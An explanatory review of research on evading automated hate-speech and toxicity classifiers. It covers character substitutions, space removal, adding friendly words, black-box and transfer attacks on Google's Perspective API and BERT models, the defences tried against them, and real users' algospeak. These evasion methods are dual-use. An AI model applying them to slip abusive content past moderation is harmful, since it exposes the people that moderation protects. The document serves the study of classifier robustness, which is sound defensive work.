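Retraining a word-based model on altered text helps mainly by adding the altered words to its vocabulary. This is easiest with digit substitutions, because the program always turns "hate" into "h4t3" and the model has only one new spelling to learn. Typos and inserted spaces are random and can change a long word in many ways, so the training set never contains all the variants. Retraining fails when spaces are removed, because each altered text becomes one very long "word" that is useful only if someone posts exactly the same text again.

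Retraining helps against added words for a different reason, since most of them are already in the model's vocabulary. The retraining data includes them in both hateful and harmless texts, so they no longer count as evidence of harmlessness. This worked less well where hateful tweets were rare. CNN+GRU with merged classes recovered only to 0.27 when the added words came from non-hateful texts, compared with 0.43 on unaltered text. The three-class model got worse, falling from 0.45 to 0.30. Hateful tweets make up about 6% of the data for both models, so nearly all the copies with added words were non-hateful, and the models could still associate those words with the non-hateful class.

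The good results may also be too optimistic, because the program drew the words for training and testing from the same lists. Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters had the same advantage, and the attacker didn't look for new words after the training in either case. Gröndahl and colleagues report on the poster that training with added common words made the word-based logistic regression model worse on unaltered text, without markedly harming the others. Training with typos improved the character-based models.

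Gröndahl and colleagues also tried to counter typos by running a spell-checker on each text before classification. For most models this helped about as much as adversarial training, raising the LSTM's score from 0.40 to 0.67, for example. *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection* (Wunderlin, 2022) cites earlier research showing that standard spell-checkers handle profanity badly and may turn a partly masked swear word into an innocent one such as "shot". Digits substituted for letters are easier to reverse, and Gröndahl and colleagues suggest a program that turns them back into letters, although they did not test one.

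The most dependable defence against changes to spacing was to strip all spaces from the training data and the incoming text. Adding or deleting spaces then has no effect on the string the model receives. This lowered the character-based models' F1 by at most 3 points. The method does nothing against typos, digits or added words, and it doesn't work for word-based models, which would have no separate words to look up.

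### Why kind words should not cancel hateful ones

Gröndahl and colleagues regard added words as a more basic problem than altered spelling, because all text classifiers score a text as a whole. That is reasonable for many tasks. For example, a film review with five sentences of praise and one complaint can fairly be called positive. Hate speech is different, they argue, because one hateful sentence makes a post hateful no matter how much friendly text surrounds it.

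A classifier that respected this asymmetry would satisfy a simple condition:

score(message + harmless addition) ≥ score(message)

Logistic regression satisfies it if no feature has a negative weight. In the invented word-based model from the first section, only "love" and unknown words have negative weights, and "I hate you love" scores 0.45. Setting those weights to zero raises its score to 0.79, the same as "I hate you", and adding more words cannot lower it. But the score of the friendly message "I hate rain, love you" also rises, from 0.40 to 0.79, if "rain" is not in the vocabulary. The negative weights had helped the model recognise harmless uses of "hate".

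Pajola found a similar trade-off in a small experiment on the Wikipedia comments, using classifiers made of 100 decision trees. When each tree checked for only one word, adding common words did not fool the classifier at all, but this classifier was also the least accurate on ordinary text. Deeper trees, which check combinations of words, were more accurate but easier to fool.

The asymmetry has exceptions, since added words can change what a sentence means. "I hate you" is no longer an attack if the writer adds "is what he shouted at me". Pajola gives a pair of sentences that differ only in their subject. One says that someone currently wants to kill Jews, while the other is a statement about history because its subject is Hitler. Gröndahl and colleagues allow for this by writing only that harmless additions "may not" change a text's status. The condition above should therefore apply only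 to unrelated additions, but a classifier must first identify which additions are unrelated.

Gröndahl and colleagues propose using methods that respond only to signs of hate, or treating hate speech as an anomaly within ordinary speech. They also suggest paying more attention to users' behaviour, which changes to the text do not affect. They did not build or test any of these ideas.

### Scoring a post in segments

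The asymmetry argument also suggests a remedy that works with existing kinds of model. A platform could split each post into segments, such as sentences, score each one separately and keep the highest score. Fifty friendly words after "I hate you" would then fall into other segments and could not lower that sentence's score.

The cost is more false alarms, because a harmless post now has several chances to trigger one. If the classifier wrongly flags a share p of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless posts with n segments that it wrongly flags is

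1 − (1 − p)^n

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per segment, this gives a rate of 2% for a post of two segments, 10% for ten and 18% for 20. The difference matters a lot because hateful posts are so rare. Among 100,000 posts with 290 hateful ones, as in the Twitter sample of Tonneau and colleagues, a 1% rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms and an 18% rate about 18,000. At 18%, even a classifier that caught every hateful post would have a precision below 2%.

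The real increase would probably be smaller, because segments of one post share a topic and an author, so the classifier's errors on them tend to coincide. If they always coincided, the rate would stay at 1%. Most tweets are also too short to split into 20 segments, so the problem would mainly affect long comments and articles.

To keep the false-positive rate at 1% for posts of 20 segments, a platform would have to lower it to 0.05% per segment by raising the threshold for flagging. Using that threshold for all posts would make the platform miss more hatred in short ones. If the platform used it only for long posts, padding would help attackers again, though less than before, because each added segment would raise the threshold for flagging the hateful segment.

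Segmenting also doesn't help with "Ihateyou love", which is too short to split usefully, or with harmless words placed in the same sentence as the insult. It can cause new errors by separating a quotation from the words that condemn it.

### The same tricks in German, four years later

The models in the Aalto study are now outdated, and subword models such as BERT seldom need an unknown token. In 2022, Wunderlin repeated much of the experiment in German for a bachelor's thesis at the University of Zurich, testing two systems. The first was HateMonitors, a 2019 competition entry that passes the output of BERT and another multilingual language model to a set of decision trees. The second was the German version of Perspective, using its score for attacks on a person's identity.

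The test set had 2,550 posts from Twitter, Facebook and a newspaper's website, of which 213 were hateful. Wunderlin's thesis used typos, digits, inserted spaces, removed spaces, and removed spaces plus "Liebe", the German word for "love". It replaced the 10 to 50 added words with a version that has a space between all the letters.

Both systems performed poorly even before the text was altered. Perspective had an F1 score of 0.34 on the hateful class. HateMonitors correctly labelled only one post as hate speech, so Wunderlin also counted its "offensive" label, which raised its score to 0.25. Typos lowered the scores to 0.24 and 0.17. Digits and spaces between all letters reduced both scores to zero.

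Removing spaces affected the two systems in opposite ways. HateMonitors flagged 454 posts before the change and 23 after it, although it splits unfamiliar words into fragments. Perspective flagged many more posts. Over 1,500 of them received the same score, 0.702, which was above Wunderlin's threshold of 0.65. Unlike the Aalto researchers, Wunderlin altered the harmless posts too, so Perspective's F1 score fell to 0.17 largely because of false alarms. Removing only the spaces from a hateful post could have made Perspective more likely to flag it.

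Adding "Liebe" lowered the scores of the posts that had clustered at 0.702 to about 0.07. Gröndahl and colleagues had proposed the extra word for this case, in which a model gives all unreadable strings the same high score until a familiar, friendly word outweighs it. Wunderlin suspects that both systems still had some equivalent of the unknown token, but Google had published little about the model it used for German at the time.

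Wunderlin also tested whether an attacker has to alter the whole text, using one sentence that Perspective originally scored at 0.95. The score was 0.97 with a digit in each of two words, 0.61 with more digits spread over three nouns, and 0.33 with digits throughout the sentence. A single sentence is weak evidence, but the question matters for both studies because their programs alter nearly every word, while people who want to insult someone usually disguise only the offensive term.

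## Google's Perspective, tested repeatedly from 2017 to 2026

The German system that Wunderlin tested is one version of Perspective, a service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw introduced in 2017. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Researchers first tried to fool it on 24 February 2017, one day after its demonstration page went online, and they were still publishing tests in 2026. Their results show how a deployed classifier's weaknesses changed over time.

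### What Perspective scores and who used it

Perspective's main score is for toxicity. By Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. This definition covers much more than hate speech. For example, "you're an idiot" can be toxic no matter who it is aimed at. Separate scores cover threats, insults, profanity and attacks on someone's identity.

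*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and was part of the comment systems of the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb. In 2017 the New York Times planned to run all its comments through Perspective, which would flag abusive ones for human moderators. Other sites could show commenters Perspective's score while they typed. *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) cites Google's advice against using Perspective for automated moderation, because its models made too many errors.

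Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores to a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that four out of five such comments are toxic on every site. If 0.8 were an accurate probability for that dataset (odds of 4 to 1), the same score on a site where one comment in 100 is toxic would mean a probability of about 4% (odds of 4 to 99). Each publisher therefore had to choose its own threshold, and researchers have used thresholds from 0.4 to 0.7.

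### Nine sentences in 2017 and 2018

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reported the first test, which used nine toxic sample sentences from Perspective's website. The researchers altered only the offensive words, by inserting a dot, putting spaces between the letters, doubling a letter or swapping two. The original sentences scored between 0.79 and 0.91 for toxicity, and the altered ones between 0.02 and 0.20.

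In this black-box attack, the attacker tries one change after another until the score drops. The nine examples are successes selected this way, so they don't show how often an arbitrary typo would work. Hosseini and colleagues found the service somewhat robust to random changes. But a misspelling that worked in one sentence usually worked in others, so attackers could compile a dictionary of successful spellings and skip the search.

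In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues submitted the same sentences with the same changes. They also tried their own attack, which removes all spaces and adds "love". The table shows three of the nine sentences.

| Sentence and altered word | 2017: original | 2017: altered | 2018: original | 2018: same change | 2018: no spaces, plus "love" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... you're an idiot" ("idiiot") | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
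| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer ..." ("st.upid") | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| "It's stupid and wrong" ("stuipd") | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.35 |

With the old changes, the nine sentences now scored between 0.38 and 0.94. Only one scored below 0.40, the service's upper limit for the label "unlikely to be considered toxic". Google had evidently updated the model. The average score rose from 0.14 to 0.72 for the altered sentences, but by only 0.09 for the unaltered ones.

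The improvement was uneven. The three sentences in which the researchers had doubled or swapped letters in the main insult scored at least 0.82, while the five altered only with dots averaged 0.61. If Google had simply trained the model on these nine published examples, their scores should all have recovered about equally. It seems more likely that the model got better at handling ordinary misspellings in general, which are common in real comments, and improved less at handling punctuation inside words, but nine sentences are too few to be sure.

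The "love" attack brought all nine sentences below the 0.40 limit, with scores between 0.15 and 0.37. Eight scored either 0.35 or 0.37, although the sentences ranged from four to 18 words and contained different insults. This suggests that Perspective, like a word-based model, could no longer tell the sentences apart once their spaces were removed.

### Restoring altered words before scoring

A publisher can also try to undo disguised spellings in a comment before sending it to Perspective. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) tested a normalisation filter that does this in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*. The filter searches each comment for disguised versions of listed offensive terms, allowing for look-alike characters, inserted separators and repeated letters. It replaces each match with the plain spelling, so "!d10ts" becomes "idiots".

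A September 2017 test of Perspective used 24 toxic comments from its website. A program disguised the offensive terms in each comment, producing 1,000 moderately altered versions and 1,000 heavily altered ones. Without filtering, the average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments when moderately altered and 22 when heavily altered. Perspective was therefore still easy to fool with disguised words seven months after the first published attack.

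With the filter, the average score was within 0.03 of the original for 21 comments in the moderate set and 20 in the heavy one. The largest remaining gap was 0.26. Processing took about twice as long.

However, the test favoured the filter. The filter's list of terms came from the same 24 comments, so it contained every word the program disguised, and the program used only the kinds of disguise the filter was built to reverse. Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano left swapped letters, as in "stuipd", for future work. They also did not run the filter on ordinary comments, so they could not measure false alarms. A filter that ignores spaces can find offensive words that nobody wrote, such as "ass" in "was sad".

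### An attack that needs no practice on the target

Hosseini and colleagues had suggested temporarily blocking users who repeatedly fail to get a comment past the threshold. This works only against attackers who practise on the service itself. In *White-to-Black* (2019), Gil, Chai and colleagues practised on their own model instead.

The researchers first trained a toxicity classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had released. Because they had full access to this classifier, they could calculate which single-character replacement would lower a comment's score most, and repeat the step until the classifier no longer labeled the comment toxic. They then trained a second neural network on tens of thousands of these replacements. This network predicts which character to replace in a new sentence, and with what, without repeating the slow search.

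The researchers altered 136 toxic sentences in this way until their own classifier scored them below 0.5, which took an average of five replacements per sentence. They then sent the altered sentences to Perspective, where the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67. In 42% of cases the label changed from toxic, which they defined as a score above 0.7, to uncertain or non-toxic. Because "uncertain" covers scores from 0.3 to 0.7, a site with a threshold of 0.5 would still have flagged some of these sentences.

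People had little trouble understanding the altered text. Annotators judged 89.8% of the unaltered toxic sentences to be toxic, and 87.6% of the altered ones. These altered sentences came from another version of the attack program, which tended to need more replacements. The sentences sent to Perspective were therefore probably no harder to read.

### HateCheck's spelling tests

The tests up to 2019 used either a few sample sentences or changes made by a program. *HateCheck*, the collection of short test cases that Röttger and colleagues ran on two BERT models, contains handwritten cases that Perspective's developers could not have seen. The researchers tested Perspective with it in December 2020, using the identity-attack score and a threshold of 0.5.

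| Type of case | Perspective: recognised | Better of the two BERT models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements of strong dislike | 99% | 91% |
| Two adjacent letters swapped | 89% | 70% |
| Letters missing | 74% | 59% |
| Space between words missing | 80% | 68% |
| Spaces added between letters | 74% | 44% |
| Letters replaced with digits or symbols | 68% | 48% |

The altered spelling probably explains most of Perspective's drop. Perspective detected more than 95% of cases in 11 of the 13 categories of normally spelled hate, including threats and dehumanising statements. The exceptions were implicit insults (85%) and slurs (66%).

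Perspective was clearly more robust than the BERT models, but it also wrongly flagged 52% of the harmless cases, which the researchers had written to resemble hate speech. A model that reacts strongly to single words will catch more altered posts as long as one telling word remains intact. The missing-space cases often leave such a word, as in "Deathto all" followed by the name of a group, so they are much easier to catch than a sentence with no spaces at all.

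Röttger and colleagues caution that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a classifier lacks that particular weakness. A later benchmark of spelling changes written by real users, *NoisyHate* (2023), points to a similar gap. Perspective's detection rate was 81% on the clean text and 67% on the altered text.

### The word "not"

Perspective had trouble with negation for longer than it had trouble with typos. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues added "not" to the nine sample sentences, changing "they are idiots" to "they are not idiots", for example. The toxicity scores stayed between 0.65 and 0.84. By September 2017, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano found lower scores for negated comments, but they were still above 0.5. In *HateCheck*, Perspective correctly passed only 4% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

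Alexiou and Mertoguno got a score of 0.80 for the first of the nine negated sentences, compared with 0.73 in 2017. Their paper appeared in 2026, but they last accessed its web sources in April 2022, so they may have run the test several years before publication. They also had a program insert "not" before offensive words in comments from a Jigsaw dataset, and Perspective classed only 0.3% of the altered comments as non-toxic. This makes the problem look worse than it is, because many of the comments contained other insults that the program had not negated.

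These are false alarms rather than evasions, but fixing them can make evasion easier. Alexiou and Mertoguno split a comment into segments with and without negation, and reverse the score of a negated segment if it is above 0.5. They then average the segments by length:

score = Σ (words in segment / words in comment) × segment score

This method recognised 82% and 87% of the negated comments in the researchers' two test sets as non-toxic. But because it averages scores, harmless text can hide an insult. If a comment combines a four-word insult that scores 0.93 with a harmless negated phrase of eight words that scores 0.03, the average weighted by word count is 0.33, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it. Spammers exploited the same weakness. The researchers could not have detected it in their tests, which used only negated sentences.

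### A model without a vocabulary

In December 2021, Jigsaw put a new kind of model into service, partly because fixed vocabularies are vulnerable to misspellings and disguised words. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe how it works. The model takes in bytes, which for plain English text are single characters. At each position i, it considers blocks of b = 1, 2, 3 and 4 bytes, represents each block as a list of numbers X(b, i) and gives it a weight P(b, i). It then combines them:

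representation at i = Σ P(b, i) × X(b, i)

The weights at each position add up to 1. The model learns how to set them during training, so it can give more weight to longer blocks in familiar words and to shorter ones in unusual spellings. It has no vocabulary, so no word can be missing from it and there is no unknown token.

To test the new model on altered text, Lees and colleagues replaced up to half of the letters in English comments with look-alike characters. All the models did similarly well on unaltered text and got worse as more letters changed, but the new model did best at every level of alteration. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. After further training on comments with 30% of their letters replaced, the new model reached 0.860, as good as on unaltered text. A subword model with the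 same training reached 0.845, 0.021 below its result on unaltered text.

This shows that the design can learn to handle disguised letters, but it is weaker evidence about evasion on a real site. The researchers altered both harmless and toxic comments. If the changes lower the scores of both equally, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, even though more toxic comments fall below a site's threshold. The further training also used the same list of substitutions as the test.

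At its launch, the new model served only ten newly added languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Polish. It also produced an experimental score for English, but the standard English score still came from an older model. German had not yet switched either. That may be why Wunderlin found so many German posts with identical scores after removing their spaces, although Jigsaw could have updated the German model before that test.

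### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw posted some updates in an online group but told users that it could not announce every change. Users also could not request an earlier version of the model. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of the updates by rescoring about 99,000 short texts that other researchers had scored before September 2020. In February 2023, 11,676 of the unchanged texts scored above 0.5 for toxicity, down from 21,744, and the average score had fallen from 0.29 to 0.19.

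Changes of this size can look like evasion or hide it. Suppose an insult scores 0.90 and its misspelled version 0.55, just above a threshold of 0.5. If an update lowers every score by 0.10, the misspelled version falls below the threshold and gets through, even though the misspelling is no more effective than before. Likewise, an update that raises every score can make an attack seem to have stopped working. Researchers can reduce this risk by scoring the original and the altered text on the same day. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues at least obtained new scores for both, rather than reusing the 2017 scores for the originals.

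The 42% from 2019 and the *HateCheck* results from 2020 cannot show whether Perspective became harder to fool between those years, because the two studies used different texts, scores and thresholds as well as different versions of the model.

The problem also affected researchers who used Perspective as a measurement tool. Hartmann and colleagues classified 223 papers, and 140 of them used it this way. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 language models in a public benchmark that was only about six months old. The share of output rated toxic changed for 13 of the models, and one model moved from 35th to 23rd place.

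### How far the repairs went

The repairs also worked on text outside the published examples. *HateCheck* used new sentences, and Perspective flagged most of the misspelled ones, including 89% of those with swapped letters. It also handled altered spelling better than the two BERT models did, although some of that lead comes from its tendency to flag harmless text.

But there is no sign that the underlying weakness was permanently fixed. Familiar misspellings had lost much of their effect by 2018, but a different alteration brought all nine sentences below the service's own limit. A year later, replacements chosen on another model still changed the label of 42% of toxic sentences. Removing spaces and adding a friendly word worked in German in 2022, as it had in English in 2018. The most likely explanation is that updates taught the model more spellings without making it rely less on recognisable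 words, which would also explain why it kept misjudging "not".

The nine sample sentences are the only English texts with disguised words that researchers in these studies demonstrably tested on more than one version of Perspective. A better test would have scored the same, larger set of altered and unaltered comments after every update, and included harmless comments to detect changes in false alarms.

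### The closure

Little time remains for such a test, because Perspective will stay active only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw gives falling demand for a separate toxicity tool as one reason for the shutdown and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can compare later classifiers with it. Scoring a newly altered sentence would still require the model itself, and the team has asked Jigsaw to release past versions of the model and its instructions to annotators. Switching to another company's service may bring back the versioning problem. OpenAI, for example, offers the current model of its free moderation service under a name ending in "latest", and can replace the model without changing the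 name.

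## Altered spellings that people use on Reddit, Instagram and TikTok

Researchers wrote or generated most of the altered texts in the tests described so far, so how much those tests matter depends on what ordinary users do. Users of Reddit, Instagram and TikTok do alter words, and Meta's engineers found altered posts on Facebook too. There is plenty of evidence that people use these spellings, but that does not show that the spellings fool classifiers, or that fooling a classifier increases harm. There is less evidence for the first of these effects and very little for the second.

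*CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of spellings collected online, separates use from evasion in its definitions. A perturbation is any manipulated version x′ of a text x, whether a person or a program made it. It counts as an adversarial example only if it also changes the classifier's verdict:

f(x′) ≠ f(x)

A misspelling that every classifier recognises is therefore still a perturbation, but not a successful attack.

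### Why users would change letters rather than words

Researchers trying to fool text classifiers have often replaced words with synonyms or paraphrased whole sentences. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, argued that such attacks are implausible on social media. To find a synonym that lowers a classifier's score, an attacker needs to know the training data or the model's inner workings, or to have unlimited access to its predictions. But anyone can insert an underscore, write "Hilter" for "Hitler" or spell a word by its sound. Readers must still be able to decipher the result, which limits how much can be changed.

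Eger and Benz base this argument on how easy each change is to make, and they did not collect posts to see what people do. The argument is convincing for synonyms chosen by a program. But TikTok users also replace whole words, such as writing "unalived" for "killed", which requires no access to a model, only an audience that knows the convention. Adding friendly words to an insult is just as easy, so character changes are not the only realistic threat.

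Eger and Benz tested ten kinds of character change on RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer and on more data. One task was to recognise toxic comments. The model's AUC, the ranking measure that Lees and colleagues also used, was 0.93 on unaltered comments. A program then altered 20%, 50% or 80% of the words. With 80% altered, inserting symbols into words lowered the AUC by about 30%, to roughly 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Look-alike characters lowered it even more. Removing vowels reduced it by about 15%, and phonetic spellings and joined words by at most about 10%.

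Joining words had little effect in Eger and Benz's tests, whereas removing all spaces defeated every word-based model in the Aalto experiments. Eger and Benz suggest that RoBERTa's subword tokeniser can partly separate joined words. Their program also made each further join less likely, which avoided very long strings. They suspect that ordinary typos did limited damage because the toxic comments used for training already contained many of them.

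Damage grew roughly in line with the number of characters changed, so the results at the 80% level are weak evidence of what happens when a user disguises one offensive word. The researchers relied on earlier research on reading instead of testing whether people could read the altered comments. They also included one alteration, shuffling all the letters of a word, that they did not expect people to be able to read.

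Adversarial training recovered an average of 12 percentage points on toxic comments when the model was trained on the same kind of change used to test it, and 9 points when it was trained on every kind except that one. This is encouraging for platforms, which cannot know the next trick in advance, but much of the damage from the strongest attacks remained.

### Collecting spellings from real comments

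*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) searched more than 18 million texts for altered spellings that people had actually used. The texts came from nine datasets, which included tweets, search queries, and comments from Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites. About two thirds were hateful comments on online news.

Their program finds variants by sound, using an extended version of Soundex, an old method for matching surnames. Soundex keeps a name's first letter, drops the vowels and converts the remaining consonants to digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The extended version also recognises look-alike characters, such as "@" for "a", and can keep more than one letter at the start. In this version, "Democrats" and "demokRATs" share the code DE5263. The program retrieves every spelling that has the same code as a given word and is within a set number of single-character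 edits of it. Raising that limit catches more variants but also brings in more unrelated words.

The search found over 600,000 variants, counting each spelling once regardless of how many posts used it. The count doesn't show why people wrote them. Some users may have wanted to avoid a filter, but others made typing errors, stretched a word for emphasis ("diiirty") or added a second insult ("demokRATs"). The researchers also chose datasets likely to contain offensive language. The collection is therefore strong evidence that people use altered spellings, but it can't show how common they are on any platform.

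Le and colleagues then checked whether people use the spellings that attack programs generate. For five offensive words, they counted how many of these spellings at least 50 people had used on Reddit. For more than 3,000 offensive words, they looked for the spellings in 34 million news comments. The table also gives each attack's success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier gets wrong after the attack changes them. The rates are averaged over two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and three datasets of toxic, hateful or bullying texts.

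| Source of the spellings | Variants found on Reddit | Variants found in news comments | Attack success | Attack success after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, collected by Le and colleagues | 82% | 56% | 80% | 74% |
| TextBugger, which imitates typos | 52% | 7% | 81% | 66% |
| VIPER, which adds accents | 3% | 0.1% | 54% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug, which uses look-alike characters | 0% | 0.3% | 51% | 2% |

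Spellings collected from online comments naturally turn up in other online comments, so the low figures for the programs are more informative. People almost never used the spellings that VIPER and DeepWordBug produced for these words, and normalisation made both attacks nearly harmless. Testing only with such programs can therefore make a classifier look vulnerable to changes that few people make, or make a defence look better than it would be against real users.

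Normalisation here meant removing accents, converting look-alike characters to ordinary letters and running a spelling corrector. The corrector helped less against human-written variants because they follow no fixed rules. Someone can repeat a letter until the spelling is too far from the original for a corrector to match.

Human-written variants were also easier to understand. Le and colleagues showed crowdworkers and professional annotators pairs of texts that had both fooled BERT, one altered with human-written spellings and the other by TextBugger. They more often judged the version with human-written spellings to be closer to the original meaning and more likely to come from a person. For example, TextBugger changed "dumb" to "dub", while the collected human spellings included "dummb".

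### How often an ordinary variant fools a classifier

The 80% success rate is for spellings that people wrote but a program selected, using repeated access to the classifier. The program first works out which words matter most to the classifier. It then tries the collected variants of each word, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and continues until the verdict changes. The rate therefore does not mean that four out of five disguised insults get through. The paper's abstract gives higher rates, 83% for BERT and 91% for RoBERTa, but these are for a version of the attack that could also use TextBugger's edits.

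In a test of Perspective, the effect of altered spellings depended heavily on how they were selected. Le and colleagues took 200 toxic texts and replaced words with human-written variants at random. Perspective's score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when a quarter of each sentence was altered, and to 0.82 when half was. When the program could choose the most damaging spellings, including TextBugger's, the score fell to 0.12. The paper calls this score precision, but precision would always be 1 on a sample with only toxic texts, so it is presumably the detection rate.

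*NoisyHate* reports a similar result for spellings that no program had selected for their effect on the classifier. The 2023 version has 1,339 sentences into which researchers inserted spellings coined by people. According to the abstract of the final version (2025), people also verified the variants, which differ in character from program-generated ones. Perspective's detection rate fell from 81% to 67%, so at least 17% of the sentences it had detected got through after the change. The figure is at least 14% in Le and colleagues' random test with half the words altered.

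The two studies used different texts and probably different versions of Perspective, so their close agreement may be a coincidence. Still, both suggest that an arbitrary human spelling fools a classifier like Perspective in a minority of cases, and that the very high success rates come from trying many alternatives. Most users won't try that many alone, but a community could do it collectively if posts with unsuccessful spellings disappear and members copy the spellings that remain.

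Le and colleagues trained a BERT model on human-written altered spellings from a collection of news comments, separate from the texts that supplied the attack's spellings. This training cut the attack's success rate from 71–82% to 30–41%. Because the sources were separate, this is a fairer test than the earlier retraining experiments on spam and hate speech.

The attack succeeded even less often, 2% to 15% of the time, against a model that received only the sound codes. But the attack could use only variants that sounded like the original, so the test favoured a model that ignores spelling. When the attack could also use TextBugger's edits, which need not preserve the sound, it succeeded at least 86% of the time on two of the three datasets.

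### Respelled tags on Instagram

The studies of collected spellings don't report what happened to the original posts. Research on Instagram comes closer, because it followed how users responded to a real restriction. Instagram had blocked searches for some tags that promote eating disorders, such as "thinspiration", and attached warnings to others. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor et al., 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 in the communities that used these tags.

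Users moved to respelled tags, such as the variant of "thigh gap" in the paper's title, and the spellings became more complex over time. The respelled tags evaded the restriction because the list blocked only exact tags. This is not evidence about classifiers, which, unlike a list of tags, give scores and learn from examples.

Participation and support, measured by activity such as likes and comments, were 15% to 30% higher in communities that used the variants. Georgia Tech's press release, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), adds that posts with the new tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than those in the wider community. The rest of its headline claims that banning words makes matters worse.

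The findings do not establish this. Instagram applied the restrictions to everyone, so there was no similar unrestricted community for comparison. The platform was also growing quickly, which could have raised activity regardless of the restrictions. The users who learned new tags may also have been the most committed from the start.

Suppose a community publishes 100 posts a week, 20 of which mention self-harm. A ban on its tags then drives away many casual members. The rest switch to new tags and publish 50 posts a week, 15 of which mention self-harm. The share of posts mentioning self-harm has risen from 20% to 30%, although the number has fallen from 20 to 15. Someone who compared only the content of the old and new tags would conclude that the community had become worse. The remaining members might in fact be worse off in such a group, but finding out would require following individuals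 over time.

*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) tracked altered spellings across more than two million posts. Altered tags became more common and less like the original, as the three in the title show. Newcomers drove the change by adopting the most extreme variants. People who used such spellings tended to stay active longer, and posts with them received more likes.

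Changing one letter is enough to get around a block on an exact spelling. The further changes may have been a response to additional blocks, but Stewart and colleagues point out that unusual spelling can also build solidarity and set a community apart from outsiders. If people use a variant for that reason, they may keep using it after it stops helping them evade blocks. The link with likes and longer membership also has more than one explanation, since enthusiastic newcomers might stay longer and copy the group's habits more eagerly.

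The practice has continued in video. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes altered spellings used together with coded images that community members understand. When a platform blocks a term, users invent another, and a system that examines only text misses the images.

### Algospeak and the beliefs behind it

On TikTok, people call such language "algospeak". The Star's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), a republished BBC report, lists "unalived" for "killed", "pew pews" for guns and "seggs" for sex. Le and colleagues' method might find "seggs" because it sounds close to "sex", but a search based on sound would miss "pew pews", which shares neither spelling nor sound with "guns".

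Users also combine text with other signals. *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, a linguistic study, found that creators alter sounds, word forms, meanings, spelling and gestures. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) examines how creators spread such changes over several parts of a video. A classifier that reads only the caption therefore receives only part of the message, even when the caption is unaltered.

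For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators about why they alter words. The creators tried to anticipate how TikTok's software would interpret a video, and changed words to avoid restrictions they considered unjustified. They also wanted their intended audience to find the video, so the altered words had to stay recognizable. The interviews are good evidence of motives, but the sample is too small to show how common the practice is.

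To measure how often people alter spellings, researchers have to count posts. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao counted altered words in the captions of more than 200,000 Chinese-language film-recap videos on YouTube, mostly from channels that are also prominent on Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in China. Film recaps are a narrow genre, and censorship on Douyin covers subjects that other platforms permit.

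The Star reports that people change their language because of what they believe, rightly or wrongly, about the algorithm. A creator may avoid a word that TikTok never restricted. If the video does well, the creator may credit the substitute, and followers may copy it. Widespread use of a word like "unalived" is therefore not evidence that "killed" would have caused a removal, or that a classifier fails to recognise "unalived".

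### Lawful speech in disguise

Much algospeak concerns subjects that platforms allow. In a 2023 interview study, Klug, Steen and Yurechko found that creators used spellings such as "le$bean" for "lesbian" when posting about harmless subjects that they thought were unwelcome on TikTok. The creators feared unjust penalties and shadowbanning, in which a platform shows a video to fewer people without telling its creator.

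News organisations also alter spellings. An audience manager at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle told Journalism.co.uk, for its article *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs*, that TikTok sometimes flagged videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. The broadcaster now puts symbols, numbers and asterisks into sensitive words. It publishes in 32 languages, so it avoids euphemisms, which are often specific to one language or group. This fits Eger and Benz's view that readers can decipher character changes without having learned a code.

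*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) surveyed 627 people in the United Kingdom who had posted on TikTok. Of these, 12.8% said TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14.1% said it had suppressed something. Respondents with disabilities reported both more often, even after accounting for whether they had posted on controversial topics. But marginalised groups did not always report more censorship. Bisexual respondents were more likely to report removals than straight ones (22% against 12%), but gay respondents were less likely to (5%), and straight men were more likely to than the general pattern for straight people would suggest.

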